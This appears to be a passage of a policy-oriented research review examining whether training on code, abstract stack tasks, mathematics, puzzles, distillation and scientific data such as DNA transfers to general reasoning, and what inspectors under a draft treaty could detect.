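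Damaging the code's structure usually did more harm than damaging its names and comments, especially in mathematics and programming, and the difference was larger in bigger models. Real syntax mattered less, since pseudocode and flowcharts often worked at least as well as the original programs outside code generation, although Waheed and colleagues count both as structural changes. Numbered steps in plain English generally worked worst. Code with misleading comments was still useful. The programming language made a small difference, with Python often best for language tasks and Java and Rust for mathematics.

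An inspector who searched for code files could therefore miss the data that matters. A laboratory protocol drawn as a flowchart, with branches and loops, has much of the structure that made these examples useful. Waheed and colleagues didn't test scientific protocols, so this is only a plausible extension of their results. Their models had also seen plenty of code before the experiments, so the results show the effect of more code on a model that could already program. Laboratories that build on somebody else's model usually start with one that can program too.

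### How much code, and instead of what

Another approach is to take a realistic mixture of training data and remove one source at a time. Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *MobileLLM-R1*, did this at Meta while designing reasoning models with fewer than a billion parameters. They trained models from scratch on the full mixture and on versions that left out one of seven sources. They then measured each model's loss, a number that is higher when a model predicts the next token badly, on separate samples of code, mathematics and general knowledge:

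effect of a source = loss without it − loss with it

StarCoder, a large collection of programs, helped with code and mathematics but had little effect on general knowledge. It helped with mathematics more than OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, helped with code. Some of the benefit to mathematics may be code helping with code, because the mathematics sample drew partly on Algebraic Stack, a collection of mathematical programs. FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, helped most in all three areas. If a regulator is worried about data with broad effects, ordinary web text deserves more attention than code.

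These comparisons were cheap. Each took about 50 hours of computing on a single chip, while training the models took about 38,600.

Zhao and colleagues also compared fine-tuning data and found that the effect of code depended on what else the data contained. Adding worked programming solutions to scientific ones raised the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 23.8 to 29.4 percent. Adding programming solutions to a mixture that already contained mathematics and science lowered the score from 60.0 to 57.8 percent. Scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, fell by a little over one point in both cases. Differences that small could be noise, but Zhao and colleagues attribute the pattern to limited capacity, since a small model that learns more about symbols may lose some factual knowledge.

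Fan, Paparas and colleagues (*The Magic Correlations*, 2026) varied the share of code directly. They pre-trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures in which code made up 25, 35 or 45 percent of the data, and tested them on 20 benchmarks. They report the effect of code as a correlation between its share and a model's accuracy. A correlation of +1 means accuracy rises in a straight line as the share of code increases, and −1 means it falls in a straight line. The correlation doesn't show how many points a model gained or lost.

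Code had the most consistent effect on physical common sense, which got worse. The correlation was −0.8 or stronger at both model sizes for HellaSwag, where a model picks the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene, and −0.77 in the larger model for PIQA, which asks how to do things with ordinary objects. The larger model also showed correlations of +0.51 for questions about social situations and +0.35 for yes-or-no questions about the world. With only nine mixtures, chance is an unlikely explanation only if a correlation is stronger than about 0.67 in either direction. The losses on physical common sense exceed that threshold, but these two gains do not. Science benchmarks as a group also exceed it, with a correlation of +0.73 in the larger model after fine-tuning.

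Code may not have caused even the reliable effects. As its share rose from 25 to 45 percent, the share of web text fell from 65 to 25 percent, and the share of reference material such as Wikipedia and scientific papers rose from 10 to 30 percent. The models may have got worse at everyday scenes because they were trained on fewer descriptions of them, and better at science because they were trained on more scientific text. To separate these explanations, Fan and colleagues would have needed mixtures that changed only one of the sources. A laboratory's own records couldn't separate them either if it had changed several sources at once.

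### Training on patterns with no content

If structure is what helps, a developer could train on structure alone. Several groups have tried this, using simple algorithms to generate meaningless symbols that follow a rule. The data contains no facts or language.

Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, used a stack, a form of computer memory in which a "push" puts a symbol on top and a "pop" takes the top one off. After push A, push B, pop and push C, the stack contains A and C. The model reads a long series of these operations and has to give the final contents, so it must keep track of every change.

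They trained models with 135 million and 360 million parameters on this task before any language training, using about 1 percent as many tokens as the language training that followed. They then fine-tuned each model on questions that take several steps, such as naming the birthplace of a film's director, which requires first identifying the director. They scored the answers by F1, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

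In the smaller model, stack training raised the score on MuSiQue, the set with the strictest chains of reasoning, from 38.1 to 42.0, and the scores on the other two sets by 2.2 and 0.9 points. The larger model improved on two of the three sets, but Shinnick and colleagues pre-trained it only once for each condition, so luck could have affected its results more. The gains came on questions where each step depends on the one before, with no consistent benefit on questions that compare two independent facts, such as which of two films came out first.

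They ran several controls to find out why this worked:

- **A different rule.** They kept the same sequences of operations but made each pop remove the oldest symbol instead of the newest, which turns the stack into a queue. Models with this training did worse on the questions than models with no abstract training at all.
- **A scrambled answer.** They kept the stack but shuffled its final contents before showing them to the model. This preserved much of the benefit, so keeping track of the stack probably mattered more than reporting it in order.
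- **Scrambled parameters.** They shuffled the numbers inside a stack-trained model, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement. On an artificial chain-following task, most of the benefit disappeared.
- **Different timing.** They moved the stack training to a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through language training, where it helped less, or to the end, where it didn't help at all. With the best settings they tried, MuSiQue then scored 37.9, slightly below the model without stack training.

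When the stack training came first, its benefit was still there after billions of tokens of ordinary text.

Someone who monitored only the loss would have missed this. Perplexity, the standard measure in language modelling, is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Without stack training, the smaller model had a loss of 2.91 and a perplexity of about 18, so on average it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens. Stack training left the smaller model's perplexity almost unchanged and made the larger model's loss slightly worse, so a monitor would have concluded that the extra training was useless or mildly harmful.

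The loss is an average over every token, and few tokens require several steps of reasoning. If one token in a thousand does, and training halves the model's loss on those tokens from 4 to 2, the average loss falls by only 0.002. When Shinnick and colleagues tuned their baseline, changing ordinary training settings moved the loss by as much as 0.1, fifty times more. The queue and the stack also produced similar losses, although one harmed reasoning and the other helped it.

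A cap on the share of code in training data would not catch the stack task either, since the task contains no code in any programming language and makes up so little of the data. To see its effect, a regulator would need to test for the particular ability after fine-tuning the model on similar questions, as Shinnick and colleagues did.

### The size of the effects and the models behind them

The direction of transfer depends on the ability in question:

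| Ability | Effect | Reported size |
|---|---|---|
| Translating sentences into logical notation | Gain | About 8 points when code is half the data (Petty and colleagues) |
| Competition mathematics | Mixed, depending on the other data | −2.2 to +5.6 points when code joins other fine-tuning data (Zhao and colleagues) |
| Answering questions in dependent steps | Gain from stack training | 0.9 to 3.9 F1 points in the smaller model (Shinnick and colleagues) |
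| Exam questions in many subjects | Loss | 1.2 to 2.7 points when code joins other fine-tuning data (Zhao and colleagues) |
| Physical common sense | Loss as code replaces web text | Known only as correlations (Fan and colleagues) |

In these studies, the best-supported gains from training on code are in tasks with a formal structure, where the model has to manipulate symbols or follow steps in order. These gains often come with losses in everyday or factual knowledge, and none of the studies supports the idea that code improves every kind of reasoning. Whether this counts as an advance in general capabilities depends on how a regulator weighs the gains against the losses.

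The size of the gain also depends on when code is added during training. Ma and colleagues found that adding code during fine-tuning raised two of their four general reasoning scores and lowered the other two, a weaker result than adding it during pre-training. Waheed and colleagues, however, found benefits from fine-tuning on code, mostly in mathematics and programming. A model like ether0, which was built from a finished chat model, would probably gain less general ability from a given amount of code than one trained from scratch. It would be unlikely to gain anything from the stack task.

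The most capable general models would gain even less from such a project's code, because their developers already train on code in bulk. They could gain more from a new abstract task, which would cost very little to use and which anyone could copy from a published description. Shinnick and colleagues cite earlier work that found benefits from similar data in models of 1.3 billion parameters, but those are still far smaller than frontier models.

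Most of this research used small models. Ma and colleagues trained a model with 2.6 billion parameters on 42 billion tokens, which took about 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. That is about a fifteenth of the level at which the MIRI draft treaty would first require approval, and Shinnick and colleagues' models were far smaller. Results at one size don't always hold at a larger one. Fan and colleagues tested how accurately models judge whether one sentence follows from another. Training on educational web pages instead of lightly filtered ones raised accuracy by 5.0 points in the 240-million-parameter model but lowered it by 4.4 points in the 1-billion-parameter model.

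## What training on mathematics and puzzles does to other reasoning

Ether0's main training was reinforcement learning on chemistry questions. Researchers have studied reinforcement learning of this kind mostly with mathematics, because a program can check a numerical answer instantly and competition problems are hard enough to leave models room to improve. If training on mathematics makes a model better at science or programming, training on chemistry might have similar effects.

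### The same problems taught in two ways

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared over 20 published reasoning models that do well in mathematics with their base models. One of them, like ether0, started from a Mistral-Small chat model, which its developers taught to reason using supervised fine-tuning. After this training, its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 49.3 to 66.8 percent, and its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, rose from 26.4 to 34.6. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, fell from 81.8 to 24.7. A model can therefore get much worse at following instructions while its scientific reasoning improves, and the same could be true of ether0.

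Published models differ in size, data and much else, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion parameters, on 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, using GRPO and a reward for a correct final answer. The other two learned by imitating solutions with correct answers from a larger model, Qwen3-32B. One of these imitated solutions from Qwen3-32B's thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering, and the other imitated solutions in which it answered directly.

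| Benchmark | What it tests | Base model | Reinforcement learning | Imitation, with thinking | Imitation, without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 16.0 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 9.3 | 38.0 | 37.0 | 13.0 |
| MATH500 | Competition mathematics | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 77.2 |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad mathematics | 27.9 | 33.8 | 25.0 | 22.7 |
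| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.3 |
| HeadQA | Healthcare exams | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 | 35.0 |
| CoQA | Questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 | 66.1 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |
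| HaluEval | Spotting made-up facts | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

Reinforcement learning raised every score, including those in fields far from mathematics. Imitation with thinking did nearly as well on most of the mathematics and on GPQA, but it made the model worse at programming and on all four tests at the bottom of the table. The paper gives 60.0 as the reinforcement-learning model's average on GPQA, LiveCodeBench, ACPBench and HeadQA, but the four scores average 51.0, so that model's lead over the better imitation model is about 6 points instead of 15.

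Some of the damage from imitation may come from its learning rate, which was 50 times higher than the rate for reinforcement learning. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Repeating the imitation training at lower rates would have shown how much of the difference came from the learning rate.

How the tests were scored probably matters too. Huan and colleagues also tested the finished chat version of Qwen3-14B, which can switch its thinking on or off. With thinking off, it scored 90.5 on IFEval and 70.7 on HaluEval. With thinking on, it scored 42.9 and 5.5. The same model produced both sets of scores, so the low ones can't mean it lacked the ability. In one of the paper's examples, the model has to repeat the request word for word and then write a resignation email. The reinforcement-learning model does this. An imitation-trained model begins "Okay, so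 I need to", which breaks the rule, and has not finished the email after more than 3,000 tokens of repetitive text. But thinking aloud can't explain all of the damage, because the copy trained to imitate direct answers scored only 41.4 on IFEval.

### An index that depends on weak baselines

Huan and colleagues summarise transfer in one number, the Transferability Index. It starts from the relative gain on each benchmark:

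relative gain = (new score − base score) ÷ base score

Transferability Index = average relative gain outside mathematics ÷ average relative gain in mathematics × 100

An index of 50 means the other field improved half as much as mathematics, in relative terms. A negative index means the other field got worse while mathematics improved.

The reinforcement-learning model's relative gains on the four mathematics benchmarks were 328, 309, 45 and 21 percent, an average of 176. Its gains on the four other reasoning benchmarks were 35, 37, 511 and 7 percent, an average of 148. Dividing 148 by 176 and multiplying by 100 gives an index of about 84, but the published figure is 79.6.

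The gain of 511 percent comes from ACPBench, where the base model scored only 10.7. Leaving out that benchmark changes the result completely:

| Training | Index printed | Index recomputed | Without ACPBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 79.6 | 83.9 | 15.0 |
| Imitation, with thinking | 68.6 | 85.7 | −0.5 |
| Imitation, without thinking | 741.5 | 741.5 | −24.9 |

On the recomputed figures, imitation with thinking scores slightly higher than reinforcement learning. The model with the highest index got worse at programming and healthcare questions. Its index is high because the calculation divides by the average relative gain in mathematics, which was only 18 percent for this model.

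The index would have the opposite problem with a narrow scientific model. Suppose a laboratory's training raises its model's chemistry score from 2 to 50 percent and its programming score from 30 to 40 percent. With chemistry in place of mathematics, the index would be about 1.4, which looks like almost no transfer. The regulator would want to know about the ten-point gain in programming, but the index would obscure it because the chemistry score rose so much.

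The base model scored 10.7 percent on ACPBench, which probably doesn't reflect its ability to plan. The questions are multiple-choice, and guessing would beat that score on any question with nine or fewer options. After training, all three copies scored between 65 and 69, although they had been trained in different ways and two had got worse at programming. Most likely, the base model often failed to give an answer that the scoring program could read, and any of the three kinds of training fixed this. The gains of 15.1 points on GPQA and 10.9 on LiveCodeBench are better evidence of transfer, because the base model was already giving many usable answers on those tests.

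In the audit of published models, the index for the non-reasoning tests was negative for all nine models trained by imitation and positive for five of the six trained by reinforcement learning. But all six reinforcement-learning models started from raw base models, while seven of the nine imitation models started from chat models, which had more instruction-following ability to lose. For other kinds of reasoning, the two groups' scores on the index overlap. DAPO-Qwen-32B, trained by reinforcement learning, has an index of 15.8, while a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained by imitation has 33.4. The paper also reports an index for two models whose base versions scored zero on both AIME tests, although the formula would require dividing by zero in those cases.

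### What changed inside the models

An inspector with access to a model's parameters might hope to replace benchmarks with measurements of how much training changed the model internally. Huan and colleagues made several such measurements.

Each layer of a model represents the text it has read so far as a long list of numbers. The researchers reduced these lists to two dimensions, averaged them, and measured how far training had moved the average. On mathematics questions, it moved by 8.5 units for the reinforcement-learning model, 19.2 for imitation with thinking and 21.4 for imitation without. They also measured how much each model's probabilities for the next token differed from the base model's, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. On instruction-following prompts, the divergence was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after imitation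 without thinking. On a mathematical word problem, the base model would have ranked 15 of the reinforcement-learning model's tokens differently, compared with 390 for an imitation-trained model.

This makes sense given how the two methods work. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, so it mostly strengthens responses the model was already fairly likely to produce. Imitation trains the model to reproduce another model's wording, including many habits unrelated to getting the answer right.

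Reinforcement learning therefore changed the model least, and its gains transferred most broadly. An inspector who took a large internal change as a sign of general improvement would have flagged the wrong models. A small change wouldn't be a reliable sign either. On the non-reasoning tests, the internal representations moved almost as far after reinforcement learning (36.9) as after imitation with thinking (38.2), but the average score rose by about 8 points after reinforcement learning and fell by about 25 after imitation with thinking.

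### Learning to reason for longer

Training a model to imitate worked solutions doesn't always hurt its other abilities. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* that the effect depends a lot on what the solutions look like.

Training on short mathematical solutions transferred poorly to other reasoning. The researchers trained two versions of Mistral-7B on a mixture of mathematics and ordinary conversation. Each scored lower than a version trained on conversation alone on six of eight general reasoning benchmarks. Further pre-training on mathematical text worked somewhat better, improving six of the eight scores for one model and four for another.

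Long solutions had a very different effect. LIMO is a version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct that its developers trained on just 817 mathematics problems, with solutions that include checks and corrections. Its score rose from 50.0 to 55.1 on GPQA and from 65.4 to 73.1 on LogiQA, a set of logic questions. Zhou and colleagues report these as relative gains of 10.2 and 11.8 percent. The largest gain was on ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles about matching people with their houses, pets and so on, from 26.4 to 44.5.

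The 817 mathematics problems probably taught the model little science. Zhou and colleagues think the training instead switched on a habit of reasoning at length, which the model then used everywhere. Its average answer on GPQA grew from 443 tokens to 3,990.

The researchers tested this idea on a similar model, s1.1, which was trained on 1,000 mostly mathematical examples. They had GPT-4o shorten the solutions, then repeated the training. The model scored 73.9 on LogiQA when trained on the long solutions and 59.6 when trained on the short ones, compared with 65.4 before either training. Both versions were trained on the same questions, so the subject can't explain the difference. On GPQA, however, the version trained on short solutions beat the original model by 3.5 points. Shortening the solutions probably also removed much of the checking and correcting, and that loss may matter more than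 the change in length.

A regulator who classified this training by subject would miss its most important feature, the use of long, self-correcting solutions. A chemistry laboratory that trained a model on such solutions might see a similar effect, though Zhou and colleagues didn't test chemistry.

Longer answers can't explain every gain. The same paper reports that after reinforcement learning on mathematics, Qwen2.5-32B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, rose from 79.7 to 92.2, while its average answer shrank from 421 tokens to 320. On GPQA, its answers got longer but its score stayed at 53.0.

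The measured size of the effect also depends heavily on who does the testing. In their audit, Huan and colleagues found that LIMO's GPQA score had risen from 40.4 to 62.3, a gain of 22 points. Zhou and colleagues found a gain of 5 points for LIMO over the same original model. They cut answers off at 8,192 tokens, which may have held down LIMO's score, but that wouldn't explain why the original model, whose answers were short, scored ten points higher in their tests than in Huan and colleagues' tests.

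### From puzzles to hard mathematics

If training transfers a way of reasoning, then training that contains no mathematics should also improve a model's mathematics. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, tested this with OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model whose earlier training had included plenty of mathematics. They trained it further on four kinds of logic puzzle, such as connecting islands with the right number of bridges. They first trained it to imitate correct solutions from DeepSeek Reasoner, a general reasoning model, and then used reinforcement learning.

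The researchers tested the model on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 very difficult mathematics problems, and gave it 32 attempts at each. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt, and pass@32 is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in 32 attempts.

| Stage of training | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Before puzzle training | 1.5% | 16% |
| After imitating puzzle solutions | 2.7% | 23% |
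| After imitation and ordinary reinforcement learning | 2.8% | 29% |
| After imitation and reinforcement learning with a novelty bonus | 3.2% | 36% |

The researchers prefer pass@32 because a higher score means the model solved problems on which all 32 earlier attempts had failed. A higher pass@1 could just mean that the model had become more consistent at problems it could already solve.

To find out what had changed, the researchers trained a classifier to label each passage of an answer by type, such as a calculation, a check, a hypothesis or a retreat from a failed approach. Before the puzzle training, the model almost never proposed a hypothesis or retreated on the hard mathematics. After imitating the puzzle solutions, it averaged two hypotheses per answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning then cut hypotheses by 70 percent and retreats by 80 percent, but doubled the length of the longest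 unbroken run of setting up, calculating and checking. The model had become better at carrying an approach through but worse at abandoning one. The novelty bonus, an extra reward for correct solutions that the imitation-trained model would have found unlikely, partly reversed this loss.

The questions in this experiment were all puzzles, but a general reasoning model wrote the solutions, and part of what transferred may have been that model's habits. On AIME 2025, pass@1 rose from 9.4 to 27.0 percent after the trained model learned to imitate those solutions, and by less than 3 points more after reinforcement learning. Ether0's training also began with imitation of a general reasoning model, so a similar chemistry model could pick up general habits before it had practised any chemistry.

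Pass@32 is also a weaker test of new ability than it seems. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, then:

chance of at least one success in 32 attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)³²

A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 3 percent chance of solving it within 32 attempts. If training raises its success rate to one in a hundred, that chance rises to 28 percent. The problem will often look newly solvable, although the model could have solved it before training with enough attempts.

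The benefit of the novelty bonus is the least certain part of the result. The model with the bonus solved 16 problems that the model without it missed, but missed nine that the other solved. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance nearly a quarter of the time. The model with the bonus also succeeded in only 24 of 512 attempts at those 16 problems, so it solved most of them only once or twice. The overall rise from 16 to 36 percent is more convincing, although it comes from a single base model. The whole recipe took about 632 chip-hours, which is almost certainly too little computing to need approval under the draft treaty.

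### How the effects differ between subjects

Training on one subject can also reduce performance in another. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reinforcement learning, reports that training on mathematics reduced coding performance by 3.23 percent, and that training on code reduced mathematical performance by 3.31 percent. It reports a much larger drop in coding performance, 22.56 percent, after training on mathematics and puzzles together. The survey suggests that the strict syntax of code conflicts with the flexible thinking that mathematics needs.

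The numbers come from Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, who trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base with GRPO on single subjects and on combinations of them. They are percentage points, and the full results don't support the survey's explanation:

| Training data | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.5 | 67.5 | 9.1 |
| Mathematics | 47.5 | 64.2 | 22.4 |
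| Code | 19.2 | 74.0 | 22.6 |
| Mathematics and puzzles | 49.7 | 44.9 | 49.8 |
| Mathematics and code | 47.2 | 75.1 | 25.3 |

Training on mathematics and code together improved the model's performance in both. It did about as well in mathematics as after training on mathematics alone, and slightly better in code than after training on code alone. The 22.56-point drop occurred when the training data contained no code. This looks more like forgetting, or a reduced tendency to answer with a program, than a conflict between mathematical and coding reasoning.

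The averages also hide some odd results. In one run, training only on competition mathematics problems raised the model's score on HumanEval from 70.1 to 82.0 but lowered its score on MBPP from 64.8 to 39.2. Both tests are sets of short programming tasks, so a real change in programming ability should have moved both scores in the same direction. The MBPP prompts included three worked examples and the HumanEval prompts had none, so the training may have changed how the model responded to the layout of the prompt.

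The reported transfer from mathematics to puzzles has a similar weakness. Part of it comes from ZebraLogic, where the base model scored 0.3 percent before training on mathematics and 18.4 percent after. The chat version, which could already answer questions in a set format, fell from 31.5 to 24.6 percent after the same training. So the base model's gain probably came mostly from learning the answer format. On the other puzzle test, about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth, the chat version improved from 10.1 to 26.9 percent, which is harder to dismiss.

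Li and colleagues also tested how much a model's score depends on the template, the fixed wording around each question. They changed only the template for a chat model they had trained on the liar puzzles. The model scored 73.2 on MATH500 with the template used in training, but 1.8 with the standard template for Qwen models. A regulator who used only the standard template would have wrongly recorded a loss of nearly all the model's mathematical ability.

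Training the same model on different subjects can show how much of a gain does not depend on the subject. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base separately on 5,000 questions from each of four fields. Its score on the mathematics benchmark MATH500 rose by 25.7 points after training on mathematics, 24.2 after logic, 20.8 after science and 18.2 after puzzles. Training on any of the four fields therefore raised the score by at least 18 points. If the study had trained the model only on science, readers might have credited the 20.8-point gain in mathematics to the science questions.

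Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. Training on mathematics added 9.0 points on the logic test, compared with 76.6 from training on logic. Mathematics training also raised the GPQA score from 10.7 to 19.6 percent, but guessing among GPQA's four options would give 25 percent, so this is poor evidence of better scientific reasoning. Yang and colleagues suggest that mathematics improves so easily because the model had already seen so much of it in pre-training. Luo and colleagues report that other research likewise holds that reinforcement learning in mathematics, code and science mainly draws out knowledge the model already has.

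The order of training also mattered. A model that learned science first and mathematics second scored 25.4 percent in science, 12.9 points lower than after science alone. A model trained in the reverse order scored 40.8 percent. A regulator therefore can't give each dataset a fixed rating for how much it transfers, because the same questions had opposite effects depending on what the model had already learned.

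### Skills that come from a teacher

In the experiments so far, researchers trained models on one subject and looked for effects on others. In distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher model, the subject of the training questions is an even less reliable guide to what the student learns.

Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, studied a form called on-policy distillation. The student writes its own answer to a question, and the teacher then rates every token in it:

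score for a token = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

The method scores each token by comparing the probabilities that the teacher and the student give it, without checking whether the answer is right. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 40 percent and the student gives it 20 percent, the score is log 2, or about +0.7, and training makes that token more likely. If the teacher gives the token a lower probability than the student does, the score is negative and training makes it less likely.

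Some of the teacher models in these experiments were especially good at mathematics. When their students trained only on questions about code or science, they improved at mathematics and approached the teachers' level. Training on questions that tested instruction-following also improved students' mathematics, and students that trained only on mathematics questions improved at programming. This transfer between subjects happened mainly when the teacher and student came from the same base model. A stronger teacher from a different base model often helped less, and its effect was more limited to the subject of the questions.

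The difficulty of the questions hardly mattered. Mathematics problems that the teacher failed in all four attempts were as useful as problems it always solved, and even primary-school arithmetic gave over 80 percent of the usual gain. Li and colleagues conclude that distillation passes on the teacher's way of reasoning, not its answers to particular problems. In support of this conclusion, training lowered the student's GPQA score when the teacher was worse at science than the student, whether the training questions were about science or mathematics.

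Suppose, then, that the chemistry laboratory distils a strong general model into its own using only chemistry questions. If the two models share a base model, the chemistry model could gain much of the general model's mathematical ability. An inspector who read every training question would find only chemistry. The inspector would learn more from finding out which general model was used and whether the two share a base model.

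### New ability, better use or answer format

After training on one subject, a model can score higher on others for at least three reasons. It may have gained a new ability. It may have become better at using one it already had, for instance by reasoning for longer or settling on the right approach more often. Or it may have learned to answer in the format the test requires.

Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, measured these causes separately, although they tested the same skill they had trained. They gave Qwen3-4B false mathematical statements and asked for counterexamples. (For "every prime number is odd", the counterexample is 2.) A program checked whether each answer had the right form and whether it was correct.

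Before training, 45 percent of the answers had the right form and 30 percent were correct. Imitation raised the share in the right form to 100 percent, but correct answers rose only to 35 percent, an increase small enough to be chance. Reinforcement learning then raised correct answers to 50 percent, while the share in the right form stayed at 97 or 98 percent, so format can't explain that gain.

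Most of the gain from reinforcement learning can be explained by the model becoming more likely to give answers it could already find. With one attempt at each problem, reinforcement learning raised the rate of finding a correct counterexample by 15 percentage points. With eight attempts, it raised the rate by only 3 or 4 points, from 64 percent for the imitation-trained model to 67 or 68 percent.

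Imitation training, which used only examples of false statements, also cut the model's success rate at recognising true theorems from 27 percent to zero. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only valid counterexamples raised that rate to 65 percent.

To separate the three explanations for transfer, a researcher would need two copies of the base model. One would get the full training in mathematics or chemistry. The other would practise easy questions from an unrelated field, just until it reliably answered in the right form. Both would then take hard tests in subjects that neither had trained on, with the same allowance of tokens and hundreds of attempts at each problem. The explanations predict different results:

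| Explanation | Copy trained only on format | Same copy with many attempts | Fully trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer format | Improves as much as the fully trained model | Adds nothing to the comparison | No advantage |
| Better use of existing ability | Falls behind on a single attempt | Catches up | More reliable or quicker |
| New ability | Falls behind | Still fails | Solves problems that the other copy can't |

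None of these studies ran the whole comparison, but their partial results are fairly consistent. Learning the answer format probably explains many of the largest gains, especially where a base model initially scored below chance. Better use of existing abilities is the most natural explanation for the gains in LIMO, which trained on only 817 examples. The puzzle experiment is the best candidate for a new ability, though 32 attempts are too few to be sure. Distillation can clearly give a student model skills it didn't show before, but the teacher model already had those skills.

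Better use of existing ability matters to a model's users, even if the base model could have solved the same problems eventually. A program that works on the first attempt is much more useful than one that works on the fiftieth, particularly when nobody can automatically identify the successful attempt. This counts as an advance in general capabilities if the law compares a model with its base model in ordinary use, but it matters much less under a law about the frontier, because the developers of the most capable models already train them to reason at length.

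## What training on proteins, genomes, materials and chemistry does

Every model in the experiments on mathematics and code could read and write text, so researchers could test it on other subjects before and after training. The training data for many narrow scientific models contains no sentences. Such a model may have learned something of general use, but researchers can't detect it with a written test.

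A laboratory can train a new model on scientific data alone, give a language model further training in one science, as FutureHouse did with ether0, or connect a scientific model to a language model. Researchers have measured the general abilities of several language models after further training, but have done little to test those of models trained on scientific data alone.

### What the scientific models take in and put out

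Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional position of each atom in a protein from the protein's amino acid sequence and related sequences from other species. *Benchmarking Protein Structure Tokenizers as Generation Targets for Language Models* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) notes that AlphaFold calculates these positions directly, whereas ESM3 first turns a protein's shape into a kind of text. ESM3 gives each amino acid one of 4,096 codes for the shape of the chain around it, and a decoder converts the codes into positions.

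Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, reads DNA and predicts which of four chemical letters (A, C, G or T) comes next. Its training data covered all the main branches of life and held about 9.3 trillion letters from more than 128,000 genomes, according to *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (2025). Biologists use it to judge whether a mutation is likely to be harmful and to write new stretches of DNA. The largest version has 40 billion parameters, and training it took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the level at which the MIRI draft treaty would ban a training run.

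Meta's materials model UMA takes in the element and position of every atom in a molecule or crystal and predicts the energy of the whole arrangement and the force on each atom. A chemist can use the forces to calculate where the atoms will move next, then repeat the process many times to simulate a crystal melting or a molecule reacting.

None of these models can take an ordinary reasoning benchmark. UMA and AlphaFold can't read a question or write an answer. ESM3 can accept a keyword for a protein's function, but it outputs a protein. Evo 2 reads and writes DNA sequences, so a tester could encode English using four DNA letters for each character. Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) reject such encodings in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* because the resulting sequences would be unlike anything in the model's training data. The model would almost certainly score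 zero even if it could reason perfectly well about patterns in DNA, so any fair test of its general abilities has to avoid language.

### Learning a rule from examples in DNA

Breslow and colleagues designed such a test for in-context learning, in which a model works out a rule from examples in its input without changing its parameters. Chatbot users rely on this when they show a chatbot three reformatted addresses and ask it to reformat the rest. Almost all earlier evidence of in-context learning came from models trained on human language.

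The researchers wrote 100 rules that turn one string of eight 0s and 1s into another. One rule flips every digit, so that 01011100 becomes 10100011. Others reverse the string, shift it along or show which digit is more common. For Evo 2, the researchers replaced 0 and 1 with two randomly chosen DNA letters and used another letter to separate the examples. For the Qwen3 language models, they used random digits. They gave each model between 1 and 128 examples of a rule and tested whether it could convert a new string exactly. As a baseline, they calculated the score from always giving the most common answer among the examples.

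With one example, Evo 2 did much worse than the baseline. Its accuracy rose by a similar amount each time the number of examples doubled, and with 128 examples the two larger versions got more than 40 percent right. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, which took slightly more computing to train than the largest Evo 2, got nearly 35 percent.

This doesn't mean Evo 2 reasons better. Breslow and colleagues acknowledge that the layout may have favoured Evo 2, since its training data consisted entirely of long strings made from a few repeated letters. Qwen3 copied only one string in eight correctly in this layout, but copied easily when the examples had arrows and line breaks. Qwen3's scores also rose sharply when the researchers used actual 0s and 1s. The comparison with the baseline is more convincing, because a model can't beat the baseline without using the new string in its answer.

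Training on DNA alone therefore produced an ability that is, in principle, useful across many unrelated tasks. In practice, someone would have to encode each task in DNA letters, and the model would still fail on more than half of these very short puzzles. The ability had also stopped improving by 7 billion parameters; the 40-billion-parameter version performed almost identically, although it took about 22 times as much computing to train. If pattern-finding in DNA were turning into general reasoning as models grew, the larger version should have done better.

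### Similar descriptions of matter

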